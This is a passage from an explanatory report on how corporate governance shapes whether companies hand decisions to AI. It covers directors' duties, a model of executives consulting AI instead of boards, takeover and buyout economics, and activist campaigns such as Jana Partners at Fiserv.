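| Legal compliance, such as avoiding discrimination in lending | Closer review | Strictest review |

This is a proposal for how courts should treat AI, but it builds on existing rules for human advisers. Those rules are stricter in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice required directors in *Ision* (2011) to check that an expert's opinion was plausible against their own knowledge and experience. A board that did this with a proposal from an AI would be reviewing its merits to at least some extent.

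Delaware law requires less of directors. Its code fully protects those who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers and employees. If an AI system writes the case for closing a factory and the head of manufacturing presents it under his own name, the directors can probably rely on it as an officer's report. The code also covers outside experts if the board reasonably believes they are competent and has chosen them carefully, but it refers to a "person", so it may not cover advice that comes directly from an AI system. Boards have little reason to find out whether it does as long as a manager can present the system's advice as his own.

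Delaware courts sometimes punish a careless approval. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors lost the protection of the business judgment rule because they had agreed to sell Trans Union at a two-hour meeting, based on a 20-minute talk and without studying any documents. AI makes it easy for a board to avoid looking this careless. It can produce 200 pages of analysis, several alternatives and a list of probing questions for the directors to ask. The minutes will then show an informed discussion, even if no director was prepared to reject the proposal.

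Directors also have a duty to oversee the company. Under *In re Caremark* (1996) and *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that warns them of the company's main legal and safety risks. In *Marchand*, an ice cream maker's board had no such system for food safety before contaminated products killed three people. Kahl argues that this duty may become the main basis for lawsuits about AI. It would fit a case in which an AI system broke the law and the board had not tried to monitor it. A lawful factory closure would be hard to challenge this way, because courts have mostly limited the duty to legal and safety risks and require proof of bad faith. A board that receives a quarterly report on its AI systems has probably done enough, even if another AI system wrote the report.

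Kahl also argues that directors may delegate operations but must remain responsible for the criteria the company uses to set its priorities. That would be a better test of delegation than counting meetings or documents. A board might fail this test if it adopted a vendor's model without asking how the model weighs jobs against profits.

But someone would have to sue, and shareholders have little reason to do so while the AI system's decisions make money. Employees are usually more likely to object to a profitable decision that the board didn't review, but Ahern points out that they generally have no right to enforce directors' duties themselves, even where the law requires directors to consider them. She thinks British boards that replace workers with AI are safe if their minutes show even cursory attention to employees' interests.

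### How AI could weaken the board's supervision

All these rules assume that the board hears about a decision and is willing to challenge the chief executive. Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, use a mathematical model to ask how AI might change that. Their reasoning goes in steps:

1. A chief executive finds a possible deal and tries to assess it. If she cannot, she can ask the board for help.
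2. Asking reveals that the problem was too hard for her, so an independent board may replace her.
3. Shareholders want her to ask, because the board's help is valuable. They therefore choose a board that is somewhat friendly to her and will not always dismiss her.
4. AI gives her another source of help. It is less reliable than the board, but she can use it in secret and without risking her job.
5. To keep her coming to the board, shareholders have to choose an even friendlier one. Weak chief executives then keep their jobs more often.

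She will ask the board only if her chance of being dismissed for it is no higher than (*b* − *a*) × *w* / *J*. Here *b* is the chance that asking the board makes the deal succeed, *a* is the chance that AI solves the problem, *w* is her bonus for a successful deal, and *J* is what keeping her job is worth to her apart from her pay.

In one of Ferreira and Li's examples, converted into dollars so that a successful deal brings in $100 million, the job is worth $4.8 million to her and the bonus is $4 million. The board's help works 60% of the time. Without AI, asking the board gains her an average of $2.4 million (0.6 × $4 million), so she will ask as long as her chance of dismissal is no more than 50% (2.4/4.8).

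Now suppose she has an AI system that can solve 20% of the problems that defeat her. The board's advantage shrinks to 40 percentage points. Her bonus also falls, to about $3.3 million, because a safer job makes it cheaper to motivate her. Asking the board is now worth only about $1.3 million more to her than asking the AI, so she will accept at most a 28% chance of dismissal. In this example, half of all chief executives get stuck, so the share who lose their jobs falls from 25% to 14%.

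The chief executive asks the board for help in both cases. In the model, having AI would tempt her to tell the board less, but shareholders prevent this by weakening the board's supervision. The damage comes from AI being available, even if she never uses it in place of the board.

Ferreira and Li also consider AI that makes the chief executive more skilled. This raises the company's value but also leads to a friendlier board, because she needs a smaller bonus and so has less to gain from the board's help. Giving directors AI too makes their advice more useful, which partly offsets this effect. But if AI improves the board's advice and the chief executive's alternative to it by the same amount, supervision still gets weaker. Ferreira doubts that directors will gain more than chief executives. In an article for the ECGI, a corporate governance institute, he points out that most independent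 directors work part-time, while chief executives use AI every day.

The model assumes that the company can't stop its chief executive from using AI or see when she does. It also assumes that the board acts as one person and gives better advice than the AI system. Severance pay is limited, since a large enough payoff could make her willing to risk dismissal, and shareholders choose exactly how independent the board will be. In reality, US stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, so a company that wanted a less independent board would have to find directors who were friendlier to the chief executive but still met the formal test of independence.

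The most important assumption in Ferreira and Li's model here is that the board gives better advice than AI. If AI becomes the better adviser, the chief executive stops consulting the board. Ferreira and Li exclude that case because it removes the trade-off they want to study, but it is also the case in which directors would have the least influence over strategy.

Their chief executive also knows when she is stuck, but real chief executives may not. Ferreira and Li cite experiments in which people who could see an AI system's answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions, got fewer of them right and felt more confident. An executive affected in this way might not realize that she needed to go to the board.

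The paper has no data to test its predictions, and one anecdote only partly fits them. When Kim wanted to avoid Krafton's payment, the company's head of corporate development warned him that firing the studio's leaders for cause would not cancel it and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then turned to ChatGPT, which responded that the payment would be difficult to cancel, but Will found that he also used it to devise a strategy for taking over the studio. Turning to AI after unwelcome advice from a colleague is roughly the temptation that Ferreira and Li describe. But the advice came from an employee rather than his board, and nothing suggests that Kim feared losing his job if he asked for help.

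In the model, the chief executive makes all the decisions and AI only advises her, so the model also does not show AI taking control of anything. A friendlier board would give her more freedom to choose between handing decisions to AI and keeping them. It would not protect her from an outsider who bought the company and replaced both her and the board.

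## Hostile takeovers and buyouts

An outsider who thinks a company could earn more can buy it, replace its directors and run it differently. The takeover is friendly if the directors agree to the sale. In a hostile takeover, the buyer goes around them, either by offering to buy shares directly from shareholders (a tender offer) or by asking shareholders to elect a new board (a proxy contest). Any of these takeovers can undo a board's policy of leaving decisions to people rather than AI, because the new owner picks the directors and can rewrite the company's rules.

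### The market for corporate control

Until the 1960s, economists mostly explained mergers as attempts to gain market power or cut production costs. The lawyer Henry Manne offered another reason in a 1965 article, reprinted as Manne (2009), *Mergers and the market for corporate control*. He argued that control of a company is valuable because whoever has it can replace bad managers. If managers make less profit for the company than they could, its share price falls. Someone who can run it better buys the shares cheaply, takes over and profits when the price recovers. Manne thought this "market for corporate control" protected small shareholders, who cannot supervise managers themselves.

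McChesney (1999), in *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control*, points out that Manne never specified how the new managers would raise profits. Manne's theory therefore applies to any source of extra profit, including letting an AI system make decisions people used to make. The old managers' motives don't matter either, because a buyer gains as much by replacing directors who gave up profit to keep people in charge as by replacing lazy ones.

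Even a company with no serious rivals, which can forgo profit without going bankrupt, can be sold by its shareholders to someone who will run it for profit. The Bet On It blog post *Maximum Maximization* gives the example of a monopoly that earns $50 million a year but could earn $100 million. At an interest rate of 5%, it is worth $1 billion. A raider buys just over half the shares for $501 million, fires the chief executive and doubles the profit, which doubles the value of the stake.

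### When a bid pays

The raider in that example gets the shares at the market price and has no other expenses. Real buyers have to offer more than the market price, and they also pay lawyers and bankers. Let *V* be the company's market value, *p* the premium the buyer pays on top of it, *c* the other costs of the bid, *d* the profit the company gives up each year and *r* the discount rate, which converts future profits into today's money. An extra profit of *d* every year forever is worth *d*/*r* today. The buyer pays *V* + *pV* + *c* for something that will be worth *V* + *d*/*r*, so the bid pays only if

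*d*/*r* > *pV* + *c*

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, the discount rate is 8%, and a buyer must pay a 30% premium but has no other costs. The premium is $3 billion, so the buyer gains only if *d* exceeds 8% of that, or $240 million a year. If the company's value is its current profit divided by 8%, it now earns $800 million a year. Its directors can give up almost a quarter of the $1.04 billion it could earn before anyone gains by buying it.

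On the same assumptions, the washing machine maker that earns $200 million is worth $2.5 billion, and a buyer would pay a premium of $750 million. Closing the factory that loses $20 million a year would add only $250 million to the company's value, so nobody would buy the company just to close the factory. To more than recover the premium, a buyer would have to raise annual earnings by more than $60 million. The $300,000 spent reviewing a major decision is far less than that, but if the company had refused four proposals as valuable as the factory closure, a buyer could gain enough by carrying them out.

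Because a bidder must pay a premium, a takeover is profitable only when the target's shortfall in value is large. How much protection this gives human decisions depends on how good AI becomes. If an AI system could raise the washing machine maker's profit by $100 million a year, a board that refused to use it would give up $1.25 billion in value, and a bid would easily be profitable. A board that only delayed the system for five years would give up about $400 million, which is less than the premium. Even a company without takeover defenses could therefore often wait to see how well AI works elsewhere without making a bid profitable.

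Bids are also harder to complete than the formula implies. *The Evolution of the Market for Corporate Control* (Burkart, Lee and Voss, 2025) describes a free-rider problem. Suppose the washing machine maker's shares trade at $25 and would be worth $37.50 with the AI system in charge. A buyer offers $32.50. A small shareholder who expects the bid to succeed does better to refuse and keep a share that will soon be worth $37.50. If everyone reasons this way, the buyer has to offer $37.50 and makes no profit.

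Share prices can also deter takeovers. When investors expect a bid, they buy the shares in advance, which raises the price and makes the bid less attractive. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, this may be why studies have found little evidence that low share prices trigger bids. The shares of a badly run company may be expensive because investors expect someone to buy it, contrary to Manne's assumption that share prices closely track how well managers perform.

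Nobody yet knows how much profit a company gives up by leaving strategic decisions to people instead of AI. To attempt a takeover, a buyer only has to believe that the amount is large and convince lenders. Enthusiasm about AI could therefore lead to takeovers of companies whose human managers were doing better than any AI system would have, and the buyer would find this out too late to help those companies.

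### Poison pills and staggered boards

Boards can make a hostile bid much more expensive. Their main defense is the poison pill, which lets all shareholders except the acquirer buy new shares at a steep discount if the acquirer takes more than a set stake, often 15%, without the board's approval.

Suppose the washing machine maker has 100 million shares at $25 and a buyer acquires 15 million of them. The other shareholders then buy one new share at half price for every share they own. There are now 185 million shares, and the buyer's stake has shrunk from 15% to about 8%. Because the company sold the new shares at a discount, each share is now worth about $19, and the buyer has lost roughly $86 million. Buyers almost always stop short of the limit to avoid this.

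A board can adopt a poison pill in the middle of a takeover fight without asking shareholders. *Corporate Takeover Defenses* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2022) reports wide agreement that practically every US company therefore has a "shadow" pill, even if it has never adopted one. A buyer can get around the pill by winning a proxy contest, since a new board can cancel it.

A staggered board slows this down because only one of three groups of directors faces election each year, so a buyer normally has to win two annual elections to get a majority. Together, the pill and the staggered board can hold off a determined buyer for more than a year. But institutional investors dislike both. Only 10% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, still have a staggered board, down from 60% in 2006, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hostile M&A Activity Could Spur Comeback of Takeover Defenses*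 (2025). Two lawyers at a firm that defends companies against takeovers wrote the article, and they expect both defenses to become more popular again.

These defenses mostly delay takeovers. Twitter's board adopted a pill against Elon Musk in April 2022 and agreed to sell to him ten days later. Lee Enterprises, a newspaper publisher, fought off the hedge fund Alden Global Capital with a pill that year, according to TheWrap's *Paramount's Warner Bros. Discovery Pursuit Follows Shaky History for Hostile Bids*. The difference is that Lee's directors kept refusing to sell. A pill helps directors refuse a bid, but they may have reasons not to. Karpoff and Wittry cite evidence that directors who adopt pills suffer in their later careers. Companies with "golden parachutes", large payments to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover, are also more likely to be bought.

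Delaware courts examine takeover defenses more closely than ordinary business decisions, and under *eBay v. Newmark* a board that used a poison pill to keep humans in charge would need a reason that served shareholders. Boards have even less freedom in Britain, Australia and many EU countries, where poison pills are illegal, and in Canada, where regulators limit them to about two months. A British board could argue against a bid from a buyer that planned to let AI run the company, but shareholders would decide.

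Investors do not always lose from takeover defenses. A young company may need to assure large customers or key employees that a new owner won't tear up its arrangements with them. Karpoff and Wittry describe research by Johnson, Karpoff and Yi in which defenses raised a company's value until four or five years after it listed its shares, and lowered it after that. Companies rarely remove them, though. Shareholders in a newly listed company might accept protection for human decisions on similar grounds, for example if its customers insisted on dealing with people. (Unequal voting rights, which let a founder outvote any buyer, are a stronger defense than anything described here.)

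### How often hostile bids happen

Hostile takeovers peaked in the 1980s, when 14% of deals in one data set were unfriendly. By the 1990s the share had fallen to 4%, according to the textbook chapter *Takeover Tactics*. More recent figures are higher, but they include every unsolicited offer, even those the board later welcomed. *Current Developments in Takeover Law and Practice* (Kirman, Goldfeld and Tetelbaum, 2026) reports that hostile and unsolicited deals made up 8% of global activity in 2023, 11% in 2024 and about 7.5% in 2025.

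The largest recent takeover fight shows that a hostile bid can become a friendly one. The media company Paramount Skydance made an unsolicited bid for Warner Bros. Discovery in 2025. Warner's board responded by looking for other buyers and agreed to sell the company's studios and streaming business to Netflix for $82.7 billion. Paramount then made a tender offer to shareholders, went to court and started a proxy contest. The board eventually accepted Paramount's offer of $110 billion for the whole company, and the price was a major reason.

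Few companies will ever receive a hostile bid, but the possibility of one can still influence managers who want to keep their jobs. They may close a weak plant or hold down wages so that no buyer sees an opportunity. Studying what managers do when the threat weakens is a better test of this effect than counting bids, which misses it.

### What managers did when the threat weakened

*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) studies the "business combination" laws that 30 US states had passed by 1991. If a raider bought a large stake in a company without the board's approval, these laws stopped the raider from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years. Raiders in the 1980s often borrowed the purchase price and repaid it by selling parts of the company, so the delay made many bids hard to finance.

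The laws applied to companies incorporated in a state, wherever their factories were, so researchers could compare plants in the same place that were covered by different laws. For example, one New York plant might belong to a company incorporated in Delaware and another to a company incorporated in California. A recession in New York would affect both, but Delaware's 1988 law protected only the first plant's managers. If wages at the first plant then rose faster than at the second, the law was a likely cause. Bertrand and Mullainathan made this kind of comparison across about 224,000 yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

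| Outcome | Typical level | Change after the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | $7.60 an hour | Up about 1% |
| White-collar wages | Not reported | Up about 4% |
| Plants closed or sold each year | 9% | Down about 2 percentage points |
| Plants built or bought each year | 6.5% | Down about 2 percentage points |
| Productivity rank within the industry | Middle of the range | Down just over 1 percentile |
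| Return on capital | 21% | Down nearly 1 percentage point |

Protected companies did not grow or shrink overall, and they spent about as much on equipment as before. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the typical manager prefers a quiet life to building an empire. Managers who felt safe closed fewer plants and opened fewer new ones, avoiding the work of confronting unions, laying people off, finding projects and learning new businesses. They also paid their workers a little more.

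Some of these findings are firmer than others. The increase in production workers' wages was no longer statistically significant when the comparison included only states that eventually passed a law. The white-collar figure comes from a separate survey of company offices that covered only four years and did not record the offices' locations. The fall in closures held up better. About a third of it came from plants that companies would otherwise have shut down, and the rest from plants they would have sold.

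For the washing machine maker, the study suggests that directors with less to fear from takeovers would be somewhat more likely to keep the fifth factory open. It also suggests that the loss would be modest, since productivity fell only slightly. It is harder to predict whether such directors would keep control of the decision. A manager who wants a quiet life might leave AI alone, because introducing it means reorganizing departments and upsetting colleagues. But the same manager might be glad to let an AI system choose which plant to close and take the blame. The laws protected managers from outsiders but gave them no reason to think harder about decisions.

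### Did the laws protect anyone?

Many legal scholars doubt that these laws made any difference. Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan argue that boards already had a much stronger defense in the poison pill, so an extra law hardly mattered to a raider. They also fault the finance studies for coding errors, missing controls and biased samples, according to a summary of their critique in NYU Law's *Adverse Reaction*. Two of those studies reached opposite conclusions about whether the laws raised or lowered the value of companies' bonds.

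*State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker 2022) reran the usual tests with newer statistical methods and found little evidence that the laws consistently changed what companies did. One would expect this result if every board already had a shadow pill.

Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, accept much, but not all, of the criticism. They point out that an earlier set of laws had protected companies in 38 states until the Supreme Court effectively struck them down in 1982. Studies that treat the whole period before the later laws as one of weak protection therefore misclassify the years when the earlier laws were in force. Karpoff and Wittry reran tests on seven outcomes, including return on assets and cash holdings, and added the missing controls. For four of the seven, the effect of business combination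 laws disappeared. For five, most of the effect came from companies that had lobbied for the laws, often because they already feared a bid. None of the seven effects appeared at companies that had their own takeover defenses.

They still think researchers can use the laws if they control for these problems. In a later survey, they add that poison pills are a less complete answer than the critics assume, because adopting one can damage directors' reputations and the pill's legal status has limits.

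Karpoff and Wittry did not retest wages or plant closures. Bertrand and Mullainathan's own checks answer part of the objection. When they used only the years from 1987 onwards, well after the earlier laws had gone, closures still fell by 1.7 percentage points and production wages still rose by 0.7%. This check does not account for the poison pill, which Delaware's Supreme Court had upheld in 1985.

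If Catan and Kahan are right, the laws barely changed managers' position, and the study says little about what protected managers do. It would not follow that protection has no effect, because the managers in the comparison group were protected too. The quiet-life findings are best treated as plausible evidence of a small effect. (Giroud and Mueller find that takeover defenses go with worse performance mainly in industries where competition for customers is weak.)

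### What buyers change

A takeover can also bring new technology into a company that would have been slow to adopt it. Ma, Ouimet and Simintzi (2025), in *Mergers and Acquisitions, Technological Change and Inequality*, studied 1,159 US deals between companies in the same industry from 2001 to 2017. They compared 2,924 acquired workplaces with others that had not been acquired, matched by industry, size, wages and type of work.

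Before the deals, about 36% of employees in the acquired workplaces had routine jobs, such as data entry or bill collection. Over an average of about four years afterwards, that share fell by 1.9 percentage points more than in the comparison group. The fall was 4 points where the acquired company had relied more on routine work than its buyer. Most of the lost jobs were in offices rather than on production lines, and the number of engineers rose. Average pay rose by 2.4%, and pay became more unequal.

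A separate data set on technology budgets fits this account. When the buyer had spent more per employee on information technology, the acquired workplaces rose about two percentile points a year in the spending ranking. Ma and colleagues conclude that technologically advanced companies buy less advanced ones and raise them to their own standard.

Mergers don't happen at random, so some of the acquired companies might have modernized anyway. Some buyers may also have simply removed duplicate clerks or moved work abroad. But the two groups followed similar trends before the deals, and Ma and colleagues' further tests suggest that these alternatives cannot explain the whole change.

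The study concerns ordinary office automation rather than decision-making, but it suggests a way for delegation to spread. If a rival that lets AI plan its factories buys the washing machine maker, it will probably install the same system there. The old board's rules reserving decisions for people would not stop it, because a sole owner can repeal them. An outsider with enough leverage can sometimes secure promises that outlast a sale. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for $15 billion in 2025, the US government demanded a "golden share" that gave the government some rights over how the company is run. Few companies are important enough for a government to do that.

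### Buyouts to install AI

Some investors now buy companies to rebuild them around AI. General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, has set aside about $1.5 billion to create AI companies that buy established service businesses. One of these AI companies, Titan, acquired the IT support provider RFA to automate much of RFA's routine work. Thrive Holdings, which another venture capital firm set up in 2025, buys accounting and IT companies with a similar plan. In December 2025 OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings and agreed to place its engineers and researchers in those companies.

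A much larger deal may have had a similar motive. In 2025 the private equity firm Silver Lake, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Affinity Partners agreed to buy the video game maker Electronic Arts for $55 billion, the largest leveraged buyout on record. The Financial Times reported that the investors were counting on AI to cut the company's costs. In a leveraged buyout, the buyers borrow much of the price and the company they buy has to repay it. Banks committed to lend $20 billion for this one. At an interest rate of 8%, the interest would be $1.6 billion a year, which would make it harder for managers to turn down a saving.

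Private owners answer to fewer shareholders, so they could in principle be more patient than stock market investors. But private equity firms buy companies to resell them, after about five years on average according to Kirman and colleagues. An owner with that horizon has good reason to make any change the next buyer will pay for, and less reason to care whether the company will still have people who can run it in fifteen years.

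So far, these investors have mostly described using AI for work such as bookkeeping, technical support and game development. People still choose which companies to buy and what to do with them. But the buyouts give control of companies to owners who want AI to do more, and if those owners later let AI make larger decisions, nobody inside the company would be well placed to object.

All of these purchases were friendly, and a board that has agreed to a sale drops its takeover defenses, so poison pills and staggered boards played no part. Most owners of small accounting firms will sell if the price is good enough, and directors of a listed company find it hard to turn down a 30% premium when their shareholders want the money. Directors who have decided to sell the company for cash also have a duty under *Revlon* to get the best price.

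Friendly deals now do much of what hostile takeovers used to do. Private equity deals came to about $2.1 trillion in 2025, and the funds still had a near-record amount left to spend. Burkart and colleagues argue that weak managers lose control of their companies as they did in the 1980s, except that now an investor buys a small stake, campaigns for a sale and lets a private equity fund make the purchase.

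## Activist and institutional investors

An activist investor buys a small part of a company and campaigns to change how it operates. Many activists are hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. Unlike someone who buys the whole company, an activist can't give it orders. It has to convince the other shareholders that they would earn more if the directors did what it asked, or convince the directors that those shareholders are about to side with it.

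### How a small stake gets its way

Suppose a hedge fund buys 2% of the washing machine maker and wants it to close the factory that loses $20 million a year. The fund may start by talking to managers in private. If they refuse, it publishes a letter criticizing the board and asks for support from the company's largest shareholders, which are mostly pension funds and firms that manage other people's savings. The ten largest institutional investors managed 26.5% of US shares at the end of 2016, according to a figure cited in *From Shares to Machines* (Emmens, Hutschenreiter et al., 2026). An activist that persuades a few of them to support it has a large block of votes.

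If the board still refuses, the fund can nominate its own candidates at the next election of directors. Newsquawk's *Activist Jana Partners pushes Fiserv (FISV) to review entire portfolio, refresh board* describes a public letter backed by the unspoken threat of such a contest as a familiar routine. It may end in a settlement, in which the directors might give the fund two board seats and close the factory if the fund stops campaigning. The other shareholders would then never vote on the matter. A stated social mission does not prevent this, as the online craft market Etsy found in 2017.

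Takeover defenses are little help, since a poison pill that takes effect at 15% ownership does nothing to stop a fund that owns 2%. Baker (2021) writes in *The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* that companies have also become easier to challenge over the past three decades. He cites the decline of staggered boards, looser rules on shareholder votes, and proxy advisers, which recommend to institutions how to vote and often side with activists.

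Activism is also much cheaper than a takeover. A bidder has to pay a premium on every share, whereas an activist buys a few at the market price. Let *s* be the fraction of the company it owns and *k* the cost of its campaign. As before, *d* is the profit the company gives up each year and *r* is the discount rate. A campaign that is sure to succeed pays if

*s* × *d*/*r* > *k*

The washing machine maker is worth $2.5 billion, so a 2% stake costs $50 million. Suppose the campaign costs $3 million. Closing the factory would correct a shortfall of $20 million a year, which at a discount rate of 8% adds $250 million to the company's value. The fund's share of that is $5 million, so the campaign would be worthwhile. The fund could profit from correcting any shortfall above $12 million a year, while a buyer needed one above $60 million. If the campaign had only an even chance of success, the fund's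 threshold would be $24 million, and it would not be worth campaigning to close the factory.

Directors therefore have much less room to forgo profit when an activist might appear. Reviewing decisions still costs too little to attract a campaign, but refusing a profitable proposal may cost enough to attract one.

AI may lower the threshold further. Activists already use it to find targets, read company filings and develop their arguments, according to Sean Brownridge, a lawyer at Cooley (cited in Elman 2026, *Activist Investing Today*). If AI reduced the cost of the campaign to $1 million, the fund could profit from correcting a shortfall of just over $4 million a year.

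A board has more room to resist an activist than to resist a new owner, though. It can outvote two new directors, offer part of what the fund wants, or wait for it to sell. *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Brav, Jiang and Kim, 2011) cites research showing that activists hold their shares for close to two years on average.

### Jana Partners at Fiserv

In 2026 the hedge fund Jana Partners pressed Fiserv, a payments company based in Milwaukee, to cut costs and adopt new technology. Fiserv had cut its forecasts on a call with analysts in October 2025, and its shares lost almost half their value within days. On the same call, its chief executive, Mike Lyons, announced a two-year program with IBM called Project Elevate. Payments Dive reports that the program was to use AI first in sales, customer service, personnel, finance and the company's payment terminals. Fiserv's managers therefore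 chose to adopt AI before Jana campaigned in public.

Jana Partners bought about 2.2 million Fiserv shares, less than 1% of the company, according to Rolfe's *Activist pressure mounts as Jana takes stake in Fiserv*. The stake was worth about $120 million at the late July 2026 share price. According to PYMNTS's *Fiserv Catches Eye of Activist Investor Jana Partners*, the fund began with private talks and supported Lyons, and Fiserv confirmed that it had been in contact with Jana.

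In June 2026 Lyons announced that he was leaving after about a year in the job, and Takis Georgakopoulos replaced him. Jana then became more demanding. In a July letter it called for a review of all Fiserv's businesses and for new directors, as Herbst-Bayliss reported for Reuters.

In a September letter, Jana called for $1.25 billion in savings at Fiserv, which had planned to save $500 million by 2029 through Project Elevate. Jana also proposed using software from Palantir, a data analysis and AI company, to simplify Fiserv's systems and spend less on older suppliers. Hedgeweek's *Jana presses Fiserv for bigger cost cuts and Palantir tech overhaul* notes that Jana's managing partner, Scott Ostfeld, is also a director of the defense company Mercury Systems. In August, Mercury had announced a partnership with Palantir to automate manufacturing operations and improve materials planning. An activist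 can apparently spread a supplier's system from one company to another, much as buyers do after a merger.

*Jana Partners Pushes Fiserv* (Scott, 2026) says that neither side commented on the letter when Reuters asked. But on November 3 Fiserv raised its savings target to $1 billion, two-thirds of the increase Jana had requested. Radar Digital's *Fiserv* (2026) reports that the company did so after reviewing its businesses and finding new ways to save, and that it was discussing selling more of its businesses. It reports no agreement with Palantir. Fiserv also planned to buy back $500 million of its shares in the fourth quarter, according to *What Fiserv (FISV) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026).

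It is hard to tell how much of this Jana caused. Fiserv had a new chief executive, a very low share price and an AI program of its own, so it might have raised the target anyway. But the company moved some way toward Jana's demands on both costs and asset sales without a shareholder vote.

Jana wanted better software and lower costs from Fiserv. It did not ask the company to let AI make strategic decisions, and people would still decide which businesses to keep. The savings could affect control indirectly, because a company under pressure to save $1 billion has less to spend on people who check its AI systems' proposals. Fiserv has cut 3,000 employees and contractors since June, and its senior management by more than 10%, according to dpa-AFX's *Fiserv Reportedly Eliminates 3,000 Positions Since June* (2026). It is unclear whether AI took over any of their work.

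### Other demands about AI

Brownridge describes a wider group of campaigns in which activists challenge companies over their AI strategies. The activists want companies to use AI to cut costs, reorganize their workforces, improve products or grow faster, and some question whether directors know enough about technology. He also expects investors to look more closely at what companies earn from their AI spending. Brownridge defends companies against activists, so he has some incentive to overstate the threat, but the demands he lists are similar to Jana's.

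Demand for directors who understand AI could strengthen or weaken a board's resistance to delegating control. Such a director is better able to find weak assumptions in an AI system's case for closing a factory. But an activist might choose a director mainly for their enthusiasm about AI.

Some shareholders have asked for more oversight instead. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, proposed that Apple publish a report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it followed. The proposal failed but received more than a third of the votes. The federation asked only for information, so Apple could have complied fully without limiting which decisions it delegated to AI.

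None of these demands would pass a strategic decision to an AI system. Activists currently have good reason not to ask for that, because they want to influence those decisions themselves. Jana, for example, had firm views on which parts of Fiserv to sell. An activist is more likely to encourage delegation by pointing to a rival that has delegated and earns more, and demanding that the company match the rival's profits however it can.

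### What happened after earlier campaigns

Research on activism mostly predates modern AI, but it shows what companies changed under pressure from activists. Brav and colleagues linked nearly 2,000 US campaigns from 1994 to 2007 to Census Bureau records of manufacturing plants. They measured how much each plant produced from its labor, equipment and materials, and compared the result with that of plants of similar size and age in the same industry.

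Three years before an activist campaign, the target companies' plants were slightly more productive than other plants. They had lost this lead by the time the campaign began, and regained it within three years. Productivity improved more when the activist challenged the company's business strategy or asked it to sell assets than when the activist only complained about its low share price or its debts. Plants that the targets sold also did much better under their new owners.

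Workers gained little from this. Output per hour rose, but wages stagnated, and the fall in hours was not statistically significant. Brav and colleagues conclude that shareholders received most of the benefit. The plants also spent significantly more on information technology, and those that increased this spending tended to improve more. This is the closest parallel to a campaign for AI, although people still decided what to make, and where, when factories used computers in the 1990s.

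Baker reaches a much less favorable conclusion. He compares activists' targets with companies that were similar before the activists intervened, and finds no sign that activism improved operating performance or long-term returns. Targets paid more to shareholders, invested less and employed significantly fewer people. Those whose performance did improve also avoided more tax.

### Why the choice of comparison matters

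Activists choose companies that have been doing badly, and such companies often recover without help. Suppose a target's profit margin falls from 10% to 6%, then rises to 9% after a campaign. The invented figures below show how the campaign's apparent effect depends on the comparison used.

| Company | Before the decline | When the activist arrives | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the campaign | 10% | 6% | 9% |
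| Average company in its industry | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Company with the same decline but no activist | 10% | 6% | 9% |

The activist seems to have added three percentage points relative to the industry average, but it added nothing relative to the company that suffered the same decline. Baker's method is designed to make the second kind of comparison.

Brav and colleagues anticipated this objection. They found that plants whose productivity had fallen by a similar amount without an activist did not recover in the same way. Improvements were slightly larger after openly hostile campaigns than after other campaigns, which makes it unlikely that managers had been planning the changes anyway. They also examined 199 cases in which a hedge fund that already owned shares declared that it intended to influence the company. Performance then improved compared with companies where funds stayed passive,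 so the funds were probably doing more than picking shares that were about to recover.

Matching on past decline therefore can't explain the whole disagreement. The two studies also measure different things. Brav and colleagues follow factories, even after a company has sold them, while Baker follows companies. A factory can become more productive under a new owner without making the company that sold it more profitable. For the same reason, spending on computers can rise at the factories while the company as a whole invests less.

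Whichever study is right about profits, activists changed what companies did. If Baker is right, a company can give in to an activist, cut staff and perform no better afterwards. Boards might then adopt AI under pressure from activists even where it makes no better decisions than people do.

### Cutting what pays off late

The effect of hedge fund activism on scientific research suggests what else companies might cut. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Hedge Fund Activism Contributes to the Retreat from Corporate Science*, Elia Ferracuti, Kevin Standridge and Rahul Vashishtha compare companies targeted by hedge funds with similar companies that were not. They report that the targets published 14–20% fewer scientific articles over the five years after being targeted. The decline was especially steep in leading journals, so the companies were not just dropping their weakest research.

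Drug companies also shifted from new kinds of drugs toward ones chemically similar to existing drugs, though they worked on as many in total as before. The chemicals company DuPont, whose laboratory had produced nylon and Kevlar, made deep cuts to research after the hedge fund Trian campaigned in 2014 against the company's spending.

Keeping people able to run a company is like funding research, in that the benefit may come long after the spending. The washing machine maker pays its planners every year but may need them only when its AI system makes a serious mistake, so an activist who expects to sell in two years could reasonably see them as a cost to cut. Unlike published research, which rivals can use for free, the planners bring much of their benefit to the company itself. Dismissing them would lower the share price and lose the activist money if investors understood that benefit, but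 investors would find it hard to value skills that the company rarely uses.

### When investors own several employers

Large investors may also influence automation without running a campaign. Emmens and colleagues study common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in several companies. They argue that companies automate more if they share owners with other employers in the same area.

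Suppose the washing machine maker has 1,000 workers in a town and a furniture company has 2,000. Workers are scarce, so each person the washing machine maker hires raises annual pay in the town by $5 per worker. At a salary of $50,000, a new worker costs the company $55,000, including $5,000 in raises for its existing staff. The furniture company's wage bill also rises by $10,000, but the washing machine maker normally has no reason to consider this.

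If the same funds own both companies, the one that is hiring may take into account that it raises the furniture company's wages. In the model, a company counts its own profit plus a fraction λ of the profit of each other company that its investors own. With λ at 0.5, the new worker effectively costs $60,000, because the hiring company counts half of the furniture company's extra wage costs. A machine that does the job for $58,000 a year was too expensive before, but is now worth buying. If the furniture company were in another town, hiring would not affect its wages, and the machine would still be too expensive.

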